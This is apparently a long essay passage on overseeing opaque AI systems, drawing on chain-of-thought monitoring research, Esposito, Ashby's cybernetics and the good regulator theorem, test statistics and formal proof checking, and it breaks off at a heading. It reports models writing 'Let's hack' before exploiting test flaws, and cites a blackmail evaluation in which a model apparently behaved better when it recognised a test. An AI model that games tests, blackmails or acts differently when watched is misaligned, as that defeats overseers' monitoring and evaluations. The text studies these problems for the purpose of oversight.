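A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a faithful explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations recommend having automated monitors read the chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Developers could then block the action or examine it more closely. The text doesn't have to describe the whole process for this to work, as long as it reveals misbehaviour often enough.

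Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal how it reaches an answer. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. For example, models that exploited a flaw in their tests have written "Let's hack" before doing so. The second is that they need to think out loud on difficult tasks. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, and information from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the text the model writes. The model therefore needs the text for any sufficiently long series of steps, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on any inclination to be open.

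Korbak and colleagues warn, however, that a model's visible reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the model, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. They also call this kind of monitoring fragile, because models trained mainly on whether their answers are right might drift away from readable English, and future designs might not need to write their reasoning down. They want developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

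*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility and coverage. Roughly, legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both are worth knowing, but neither establishes faithfulness. For example, Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is legible and includes every step needed to get to 95, but it doesn't describe how Haiku did the addition.

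Esposito wants explanations that suit the person who asked, but monitoring relies on text that has not been adapted to any reader, which is why Korbak and colleagues value the chain of thought. When an ordinary model explains its reasoning on request, the explanation is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. In a reasoning model, training can reward the final answer without grading the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training has discouraged in the answers. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show users the chain of thought, because users could report problems, but developers might then feel obliged to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which would be less informative.

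In Luhmann's terms, someone who reads a model's chain of thought is observing the model more than communicating with it. An overseer can use both text to observe and text meant as communication, but a single text is unlikely to serve both purposes for long.

### Models that need no explanation

In a 2019 article that Esposito cites, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions, people should use models they can interpret from the start rather than relying on after-the-fact explanations of a black box. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it doesn't know when.

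The bank could follow her advice by publishing its scoring rule: a base of 20 points, plus 2 points for each €1,000 of income up to €33,000, minus 1.5 points for each €1,000 of debt, and minus 10 points for certain addresses. It would not need a second program. The applicant would see at once how many points she had lost because of her address. Journalists and the bank's competitors would see the deduction too, which might be enough to make the bank drop it.

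Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, replies that this doesn't solve the general problem, and cites a dilemma that the philosopher Scott Robbins described. If people must check that a model uses acceptable considerations, they have to know which considerations should decide the case. But if they already know that, they don't need machine learning. That conclusion doesn't always follow. A bank can know that income is an acceptable consideration and an address isn't, without knowing how many points €1,000 of income should be worth. Training can work that out, as it did for the spam filter. The dilemma is real only when a model succeeds because of features that nobody can name.

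Esposito herself mentions a case that supports Rudin. An algorithm predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, which was true in the data because those patients had received intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent such patients home. In a model that gives each condition a visible weight, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and correct the mistake for all future patients. An after-the-fact explanation could also have revealed the mistake, but only if a doctor happened to read one for a patient with asthma and it mentioned the asthma.

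Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like these, which rest on a modest number of named facts and for which a simple model may do about as well as a complicated one. It is much less useful for translation or conversation, where nobody has found a simple model that performs comparably, so the choice is between an opaque model with imperfect explanations and no model at all.

### Holding someone to a reason

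Esposito's main answer to complaints that algorithms' explanations aren't faithful is that people's explanations aren't either. She accuses critics of a double standard because they expect algorithms to reveal how they reached a conclusion, but accept descriptions and rationalisations from people. If a loan officer cites an applicant's debts, people accept his reasons without examining his brain, even though he may really have disliked the applicant's accent, perhaps without knowing it.

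This is a fair reply to anyone who wants perfect faithfulness before using a machine. But the reason a person gives also restricts what he can do later, even if it was never his real motive. If the officer says that the debts were too high and the applicant returns having paid them off, the officer has to lend the money or find a new reason. If he finds a new one every time, the applicant and the officer's colleagues will notice. The bank's formula doesn't restrict the model in this way. The model refused the applicant at €34,000 although the formula predicted that she would succeed.

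A machine's stated reasons are in one respect easier to test than a person's. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and the stated reason is the applicant's debts, the bank can rerun the model with lower debts and everything else unchanged to see whether the decision changes. It can't do this with a loan officer, who remembers the first application and may behave differently when tested. But the applicant can't run the bank's model, and a failed test has no consequences for anyone unless someone is accountable for the explanation.

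The bank could take responsibility for the explanation by promising to lend to anyone who meets the conditions it gives, whatever the model's new score. The applicant would then get her loan at €34,000 despite her 58 points. The promise would also give the bank a financial reason to make its explanations accurate, because it would bear the cost when they were wrong.

### Whether only one side communicates

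Some sociologists doubt that people communicate with algorithms at all. Höntsch's *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* ("The technical contingency of communication") disputes the claim in Esposito's 2017 article that the user communicates with the machine "even if the machine does not communicate with the ...". Esposito based this claim on cases like the man with the fly. Höntsch replies that Luhmann considered such cases marginal, and that communication normally presupposes double contingency between two parties. The onlooker can ask the man whether he was waving at her. A computer can supply surprising information, but in Höntsch's view it can neither utter nor understand anything. On this reading, Esposito describes a different way of processing information that replaces communication.

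Höntsch quotes a passage in which Luhmann imagines someone calling up items from a computer system and combining them in new ways. Luhmann asks who is communicating with whom, and whether his concept is still suitable, but says he has no answer.

Höntsch draws a practical consequence from this choice of word. When people communicate, they can attribute a message to someone, so they know whom to reply to. With a computer, users can't learn from the exchange who entered the data, who wrote the program or who decided to use it. He concludes that people have to look for the answers in the institutions around the machine.

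This hardly matters for everyday uses. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's translation can say what is wrong with it and get a better one, which means she has steered the system whether or not it took part in a conversation. But the refused applicant can type her objection into the bank's chatbot and receive a polite, sensible reply without anybody at the bank learning that she objected. Esposito's idea of control as contesting a result works only if the objection reaches someone who can change that result.

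### Too much explanation in court

Esposito worries that a machine explaining legal decisions would explain "too much, and too precisely", even though such decisions at first seem ideal for her approach. She points out that a judgment gives the legal grounds that justify the decision rather than reporting what went through the judge's mind. A machine that provided such grounds would therefore seem to do all that is legally required of anyone.

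The text of a law is fixed, but every case is different, so someone has to interpret the text each time. Several reasonable interpretations are usually possible, and lawyers argue for different ones. Esposito follows the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt in treating this freedom of interpretation as a foundation of the rule of law, because it allows courts to follow their own reasoning even against the government's wishes. Ambiguity is useful because it lets people contest a decision by proposing another reading.

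Suppose a lease requires "reasonable notice" and a tenant gives three weeks. A judge may write that three weeks was not reasonable in the circumstances. On appeal, the tenant's lawyer can argue that the judge misjudged the circumstances, and in a later case another lawyer can argue that they were different. A program might instead explain that it treats less than 28 days as unreasonable and that the tenant gave 21. The lawyer can check whether the program counted the days correctly, but Esposito argues that he can't challenge its interpretation, because it carried out formal steps without interpreting anything. She adds that researchers who build formal models of legal argument admit that the detail may confuse readers more than it helps them.

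The example also shows where she overstates the point. The lawyer can still argue that 28 days is the wrong limit, and that limit gives him something more specific to challenge than the judge's "circumstances" would have. But he can no longer win the case without challenging the rule itself.

Esposito also wrote in 2021 that algorithms have difficulty producing competent ambiguity, but chatbots can now write a judgment as vague as anyone wants. Her other reason, that a machine has no perspective of its own and so can't offer an interpretation, fits poorly with the theory she uses everywhere else. If communication depends on the receiver, and a reader can turn a shopping list into a poem, then lawyers can also find several meanings in a judgment that a machine wrote.

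A vague judgment by a machine would have a different defect, because nobody could test whether its reasons had anything to do with how the model reached its result. A single case in which the program accepted 25 days would disprove the rule about 28 days, but no case could disprove a statement that the notice was unreasonable in the circumstances. Human judges write equally untestable sentences, but the law has another standard for them. Luhmann, quoted by Esposito, says that a legal argument must convince everyone "that it has convinced its author". A chatbot's judgment can't meet this standard until a judge has read the reasons, found them convincing and signed them as her own.

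## Regulating a system from the outside

A child learning to open a door turns the handle and watches the latch. She can't see the mechanism that connects them, and nobody explains it to her, but she soon learns to control the latch with the handle. Ross Ashby gives this example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He observed that we constantly meet systems whose inner workings we can't see, and he worked out how much control people can have over such systems.

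### Learning from inputs and outputs

The black box began as a problem in electrical engineering. In one of Ashby's examples, a secret bomb-sight in a sealed case had become defective, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. An engineer can only try different inputs and write down what comes out. Ashby concluded that this record contains everything anyone can learn about the box. An engineer who knows nothing about the box beforehand may as well choose the first inputs at random.

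Sometimes a system gives different outputs for the same input. Ashby describes two ways to proceed. The engineer can take more variables into account, like a chemist whose results make sense once he allows for traces of chloride. Or he can stop trying to predict single outputs and look for stable averages. People who test chatbots do both. They record the whole conversation as part of the input, and they count how often a given answer comes up.

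The engineer needs much less than a complete account of the box to steer it. Ashby judged a regulator by how well it keeps disturbances from reaching whatever it is meant to protect. He imagined choosing between two heated water baths by looking at a day's temperature records. The better bath has the record that doesn't show when somebody added cold water or opened a window. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether it is gusty outside.

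### Nine disturbances and three responses

There is a limit to how many disturbances a regulator can deal with, and it depends on how many different responses it has. Suppose the weather can change a room's temperature by anything from −4 to +4 degrees, in whole degrees, and the regulator can heat by 3 degrees, do nothing or cool by 3 degrees. The table gives the resulting change for each combination:

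| Response | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 |
| Do nothing | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Cool | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The best policy is to heat in the three coldest cases, cool in the three warmest and otherwise do nothing. The room then always ends up at −1, 0 or +1, so nine possible disturbances lead to only three outcomes.

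No policy can reduce the nine disturbances to fewer than three outcomes. No outcome occurs twice in the same row, so a particular outcome, such as 0, can occur at most three times in the table, once for each response. It can therefore result from at most three disturbances. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. If variety is measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

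The law is a theorem about tables, so no invention can get around it, but it gives only the minimum number of outcomes. Ashby's own example also has nine disturbances and three responses, but the best policy leaves five outcomes because they are less conveniently arranged in the table. The law also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If the people in the room are comfortable within a degree of the target, three outcomes in that range are as good as one.

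The most important condition is that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. It fails in one of Ashby's exercises, where a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with gin and sherry alone, because sherry suits both the first guest and the third. If a response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls to r/(kc).

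This matters when an overseer has fewer responses than the machine has behaviours. Suppose a chatbot can go wrong in a thousand ways, each needing its own correction, and the overseer has ten corrections. If the condition holds, at least a hundred different results remain. But if she also has a stop button, she can make all thousand faults end the same way, with the chatbot doing nothing. So the law doesn't rule out controlling a complicated machine with a very simple device, but she can't expect such a device to correct each fault individually and keep the machine useful.

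An overseer also has to know when to use each response. In the room example, the regulator measures the exact disturbance before it responds. If its sensor could only distinguish warm (+1 or more) from cold (0 or less), it could heat when the room was cold and cool when it was warm, but six outcomes would remain, from −2 to +3. The third response wouldn't help, because the sensor couldn't show when to use it. An overseer who can't tell a sound medical answer from a dangerous one has the same problem, however many responses are available to her.

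Some protections don't depend on knowing what a system will do. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blocks all kinds of blows, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch his opponent closely. A company that gives a program no access to its payment system is protected like the tortoise. It doesn't need to predict what the program might do with the money, but it also can't use the program to pay its bills.

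### Waiting for the error

A regulator can detect a disturbance directly or only through its effects. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat if its blood gets too cold, but the blood must cool first. Normally, nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby call regulation that responds to the change in blood temperature error-controlled. They consider it inferior because it needs errors in order to work, so it can never remove all variation.

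Most steering of learned models from the outside is error-controlled, meaning that users and developers correct a model only after it has made a mistake. This is harmless if the mistake is minor and people notice it quickly. One practical reason to look inside a model is that someone who could recognise the conditions that lead to a mistake could act before it happens.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

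Conant and Ashby seem to rule out control without comprehension. They set out to prove that regulating a system requires making a model of it. If their argument also holds for overseers, nobody can control a machine without a model of it.

The proof concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are scattered and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

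Suppose a heater is successful in this sense, but when the window is open it sometimes runs on low, which gives 19 degrees, and sometimes on high, which gives 20. Over the whole winter, the room is at 19 degrees 40 per cent of the time and at 20 degrees 60 per cent. If the heater ran on high more often when the window was open, these figures might become 30 and 70 per cent. The entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the heater can't have been as successful as possible. So whenever a successful regulator uses several responses to the same state, they all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one response to each state of the system, a model.

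Conant and Ashby (1970) admit that a regulator can be just as successful without always giving the same response to the same state of the system, though they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The title of their article, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, therefore claims more than the proof establishes. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, adds that a regulator with some randomness in its responses may be easier to build than one without. He also notes that the definition of success doesn't require a good outcome. A heater that keeps a room at a constant 45 degrees meets the definition because the entropy of the temperature is zero.

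The main objection is that this kind of model is hardly a model. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and because its angle never changes, it is trivially a function of the hole's position. But nobody would say that the putter models that position. John Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which the regulator copies the state of the system as its response, which also counts as a model under the definition. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, so it never has to work anything out.

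Control theorists later proved stricter versions, known as the internal model principle, in which different states of the environment must correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets even this requirement, because its length changes with the height of the ground under the wheel. In his view, the spring is still not a real model, because it makes no predictions about the system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

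*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment, though the model may be trivial. A regulator is good by the paper's definition if it and its environment can start in some set of acceptable joint states and never leave that set. An observer can then treat each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that internal state. As new information arrives, these beliefs change consistently with what a careful reasoner would conclude. A doorstop also meets this definition, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" that everything is in order never changes. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model is partly the observer's doing, and that it isn't always sensible to take it seriously.

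### When a real model is necessary

Wentworth's post also gives conditions under which a regulator must hold a model in a fuller sense. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, gets information in stages, and stores no more than it needs, and the later information can give it many different tasks. Suppose a ship's navigator receives reports of landmarks in the morning and learns his destination in the afternoon. If the ship only ever goes to one port, he can work out the course at once and forget the reports. If it might go anywhere, he has to remember everything he learned from them about the ship's position. Wentworth shows that what such a regulator stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the earlier information.

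Jonathan Richens and his colleagues reached related results for learning agents. In 2024 they argued that an agent that can cope with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025 they showed how to extract a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals over several steps. The 2025 result is encouraging for outsiders because, at least under the theorem's assumptions, they can use an agent's behaviour to find out what it has learned about its environment, though they can find out much less about how it uses that knowledge.

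None of these theorems rules out controlling a system without comprehending it. The child at the door has a model in Conant and Ashby's sense because she knows how to move the handle in each situation, but she doesn't know how the lock works. Similarly, an overseer needs to know how a machine's outputs depend on its inputs, in the respects that matter to her, but not which parameters are responsible.

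The more varied a system's tasks are, the more its overseer needs to know about it. The overseer of a spam filter can get by with a few facts about how it behaves. A chatbot might be asked anything, so its overseer can't list its inputs and outputs. She needs a general account from which she can predict what it will do in cases she hasn't seen. That account may still describe only the chatbot's behaviour, but it would have to include much of what people usually mean by understanding the system.

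### Reliability in place of insight

If such an account isn't available, people might rely on a machine's record instead. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this approach, which they call computational reliabilism, for computer simulations that are opaque in Humphreys's sense. Reliabilism is the older view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person who holds it can explain the process. On this view, most people who trust a thermometer are justified even though they can't explain how it works. For a simulation, the evidence of reliability includes tests of the program, checks that small changes in its assumptions don't greatly change the results, its past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

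A long-standing objection to reliabilism is that every result belongs to many groups of cases, and the process may be reliable in some of them but not in others. Suppose a bank's model is right about 98 per cent of 900 employed applicants and 60 per cent of 100 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent. A self-employed applicant has little reason to trust it, but she will learn this only if somebody has counted the self-employed separately. The number of possible groups is practically unlimited, and people who don't know what the model responds to have to guess which ones to count.

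Another objection is that a machine can reliably do something nobody should want. The media researchers Wiebke Loosen and Armin Scholl made this point in their commentary on an interview with Esposito, and Esposito agrees with them. They call an algorithm reliable if it does what it is instructed to do, but the harder question is whether the result is valid, or desirable. Reliabilists can fairly reply that they only meant to explain when people may believe a result, but an overseer must also decide whether to act on it.

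### How many clean tests are enough

The evidence for a machine's reliability often consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A machine with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass all 300, so 300 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. In general, n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

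To show that a machine fails less than once in a million times, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in all. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail 100 times daily.

Judging the results of the trials may be harder than running them, since a developer can run thousands of copies of the system at once. At one minute per answer, one person would need about 28 years of full working days to judge three million answers. If the judge overlooks half of the failures, the testers need twice as many trials to reach the same conclusion.

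### When the tests differ from use

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the machine's later use. If testers produce three million questions by rewording 10,000 originals 300 times each, and the model fails on all versions of a question or none, they have run only 10,000 independent trials. The failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, 300 times the intended limit.

Test results are even less reliable when the conditions of use differ from those of the tests. Suppose all the test questions were in English, but 1 per cent of users write in a language in which the model fails once in a thousand times. Those users alone bring the overall failure rate to one in 100,000, ten times the rate the tests seemed to guarantee. Esposito describes a program that answered questions about curtains in pictures. It began at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed,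 because in its training pictures curtains hung in bedrooms. It would have appeared to recognise curtains however many more bedroom pictures it was tested on, but somebody who knew how it worked would have tested it on curtains elsewhere, such as in a theatre.

Users also adapt to a system once they know what it responds to. Esposito mentions that people adjust their behaviour to the criteria for credit scores. Others look for failures deliberately, and a determined person may need only an afternoon to find a fault that turns up once in a million random questions. If the model continues to learn, like one of von Foerster's machines, the test results apply only to an earlier version of it.

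### Models that recognise a test

Language models pose a difficulty that bomb-sights didn't. They can use clues in the text to detect a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people.

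Whether a model recognises a test matters for control only if it changes what the model does. In Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, which by the usual calculation puts its rate below 1.7 per cent. When the researchers suppressed its internal patterns for artificial situations, the rate was about 7 per cent. Its rate in a real company could be different, because suppressing the patterns may have had other effects too. But the original 180 runs clearly weren't a fair sample of how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

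Running more tests doesn't give an accurate failure rate if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in one of every thousand cases it takes to be real. Three million tests would produce about 30 failures, an apparent rate of one in 100,000, but the rate in actual use would be 100 times higher. If the model recognised every test, the tests would produce no failures.

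Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by using real customer conversations, or monitor the model after release. But they can't be sure from the outside that a model's pass is genuine. Gurnee and colleagues found the discrepancy by changing the model's internal activity. In this case, a partial reconstruction of the model's internals makes the outside tests more informative, even though it explains very little of how the model works.

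### Correct predictions and more crime

A machine can predict accurately and still make matters worse. Esposito distinguishes predictive effectiveness from preventive effectiveness, and takes her main example from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt argued that if police concentrate on the people most likely to commit crimes, total crime can rise even if the predictions are right.

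A numerical example shows how. A town has 1,000 people in a group that an algorithm labels high-risk and 9,000 others. The police can check 1,000 people. At first they check a tenth of each group, and then they move most of the checks to the high-risk group:

| | High-risk group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at first | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Offenders at first | 100 | 360 | 460 |
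| Offenders caught at first | 10 | 36 | 46 |
| Checks after the change | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Offenders after the change | 95 | 420 | 515 |
| Offenders caught after the change | 52 | 21 | 73 |

The prediction is correct throughout, since members of the high-risk group offend at least twice as often as other people. The police catch 73 offenders instead of 46, so they have good reason to be pleased with the algorithm, but the total number of offenders rises by 55. In the example, most people in the high-risk group have few alternatives and offend anyway, so the extra checks deter only five of them. People outside the group respond more strongly to checks, and when the police check them half as often, 60 more of them offend.

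The result depends on how the two groups react. If the extra checks had deterred 70 people in the high-risk group instead of five, the total would have fallen to 450. The accuracy of the predictions therefore isn't enough to tell whether predictive policing works, and Harcourt's argument doesn't show that it always backfires. Esposito also strongly doubts that the predictions are correct in practice.

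The police may not notice the failure, because their records make the algorithm look better. The high-risk group made up 22 per cent of the people they caught at first and more than 70 per cent afterwards, although it accounts for only 18 per cent of offenders. If the developers retrain the algorithm on arrests, it will rate the group as even more dangerous. The algorithm gets data about a world that its own use has changed, but none about what would have happened otherwise, which Esposito calls a "second-order blindness". Recommendation services have the same problem, since they learn how customers react to the products they suggest but not how those customers would have reacted to the rest.

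### Oracles

Esposito compares such predictions to ancient divination. A diviner who inspected a sheep's liver followed a fixed procedure, as an algorithm does, and neither he nor his client expected to understand why the liver should reveal anything. Both methods also give answers about individual cases. Statistics yields averages that apply to nobody in particular, such as 1.4 children per family, but a diviner's client wanted to know when to sow his wheat or whether his marriage would succeed.

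The contrast with statistics is somewhat overdrawn. A customer's score still depends on how similar customers behaved, and if the model gives her a 30 per cent chance of buying something, the only way to check this is to look at many customers with the same score. But the comparison with oracles is useful for thinking about what happens when a prediction fails. People in ancient societies believed that the future already had a structure, which the gods could see. If events contradicted an oracle, they concluded that somebody had misinterpreted it, because they believed the oracle itself could not be wrong.

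Developers use an algorithm's wrong predictions to improve it. They lose this feedback when a prediction helps to cause what it predicts. In the Greek legend, Oedipus tries to avoid the prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and his efforts lead him to fulfil it. Esposito writes that the ancients saw such circles as proof of a cosmic order, whereas in a modern society they prevent people from learning. If an online shop recommends a tent to a customer who had never thought of camping and she buys it, the shop records a correct prediction even though its recommendation caused the purchase.

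An overseer can test an algorithm without understanding it, even when the algorithm influences the data used to judge it. A shop can withhold its recommendations from randomly chosen customers and compare what they buy with what other customers buy. Similarly, a government could introduce predictive policing in a randomly chosen half of its towns and compare total crime in the two halves. It would have to measure crime by asking residents whether they had been victims, since arrests rise wherever the police look harder. These comparisons measure the effect of using the algorithm, which accuracy tests leave out, but they take time, and the results may no longer hold after the algorithm's next update.

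### Technology without known causes

In her 2021 reply, Esposito asks, "How can one control technology without claiming to control causes?" She traces the question to the debate about high technology that the sociologist Charles Perrow started in 1984 with *Normal Accidents* and Luhmann took up in 1991. Perrow argued that people should expect accidents in systems such as nuclear power plants, where many processes run at once, interact in ways nobody foresaw and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in. For neural networks, Esposito asks how people can control the relationships between processes that take place independently at many levels.

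People can limit the consequences of an accident even if nobody can foresee its cause. A bank might let its model approve loans of up to €5,000 and no more than 200 of them a day. Whatever goes wrong, the bank then can't lose more than €1 million of lent money before somebody has looked at the day's results. This is Ashby's tortoise shell again, and it works because the bank knows in advance what it could lose and can count it. The operator of a chatbot can limit the number of answers in the same way, but can't limit the harm that one wrong answer about medicine might do.

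## Checking a result without following how it was made

If one wrong answer could do serious harm, people can check each answer before anyone acts on it. This is worthwhile when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, as it often does. For example, finding a prime factor of 8,633 by trying the primes in order means ruling out 23 of them before reaching 89. Checking that 89 and 97 are the factors takes one multiplication, whether a mathematician or a neural network found them.

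Some claims are harder to check than others. If a program proposes an 80-kilometre delivery route, the driver can check the length by adding up the distances. But if the program also claims that no shorter route exists, that sum doesn't prove it, because the claim is about all the other routes too.

### Twenty random vectors

A checker can sometimes save work by making random choices. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a method for matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a program gives their product as C, with the rows (2, 1) and (4, 4). The second row should be (4, 3), but the checker doesn't have the correct answer to compare with C.

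She doesn't multiply A by B. She picks a vector, here a pair of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the vector. (To multiply a matrix by a vector, she multiplies the numbers in each row by those in the vector and adds them up, so A times (0, 1) is (2, 4).) If C is right, the two results always agree. There are four possible vectors:

| Vector | B × vector | A × that result | C × vector | Error found? |
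|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | no |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | yes |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it tests only the first column, which is correct. A random vector of 0s and 1s finds the error half the time. In a matrix of any size, if an entry in column j is wrong, changing the vector's j-th number from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in that entry's row by the size of the error. The discrepancy can't be zero both times, so at least half of all vectors reveal the error. The chance that twenty random vectors all miss it is at most 1 in 2^20 (1,048,576).

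Multiplying two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the school method. Checking the product once takes three million, and checking it twenty times takes 60 million, about 6 per cent of the number needed to compute it.

Unlike testing by samples, this check requires no assumption about where errors are likely to occur. The only randomness is in the checker's choice of vectors, so the guarantee holds for any error, even a deliberate one, as long as she draws them after the program has given its answer. If the program's designer knew in advance that she always used (1, 0), the program could fill the second column with nonsense undetected.

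### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

Mathematics has the clearest examples of results that people can check without following how they were made, although the first famous case caused a dispute. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand map fragments and had a computer examine them.

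In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody can survey this proof, that is, read it through and see that every step is right. He argued that mathematicians therefore believe the theorem partly because they have evidence that computers work reliably, which makes the theorem an experimental result. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because they trust a genius called Simon, although his word doesn't show them why the step is right, even if he always is.

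A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, reduces how much people have to take on trust by checking proofs written in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in another proof assistant, Coq. People still can't survey the proof, so Tymoczko's objection stands in a sense. But they now rely on a kernel short enough for experts to read, and the proof's origin no longer matters, since the kernel would check a proof from Simon in the same way.

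### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most of the results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and over 200 do not.

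The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

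Few outsiders have got far in checking the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Others struggled with the writing. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

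Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This would help people judge the unformalised results, provided that OpenAI included the model's failed attempts. If the model produced convincing but wrong proofs for many of these problems, readers should be much more suspicious of a convincing proof than if it usually reported that it had found no proof.

Mathematicians can use a result before they understand its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, simplified his own work, although nobody had yet verified the proof and he didn't know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru, *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* ["Mathematicians worried by AI's ability to solve hard problems"], 2026, citing the Financial Times). The same article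 quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as remarking that answers now often arrive before explanations. It reports that he announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and that researchers have since verified it, but its information about the verification is second-hand.

### What a checked proof leaves open

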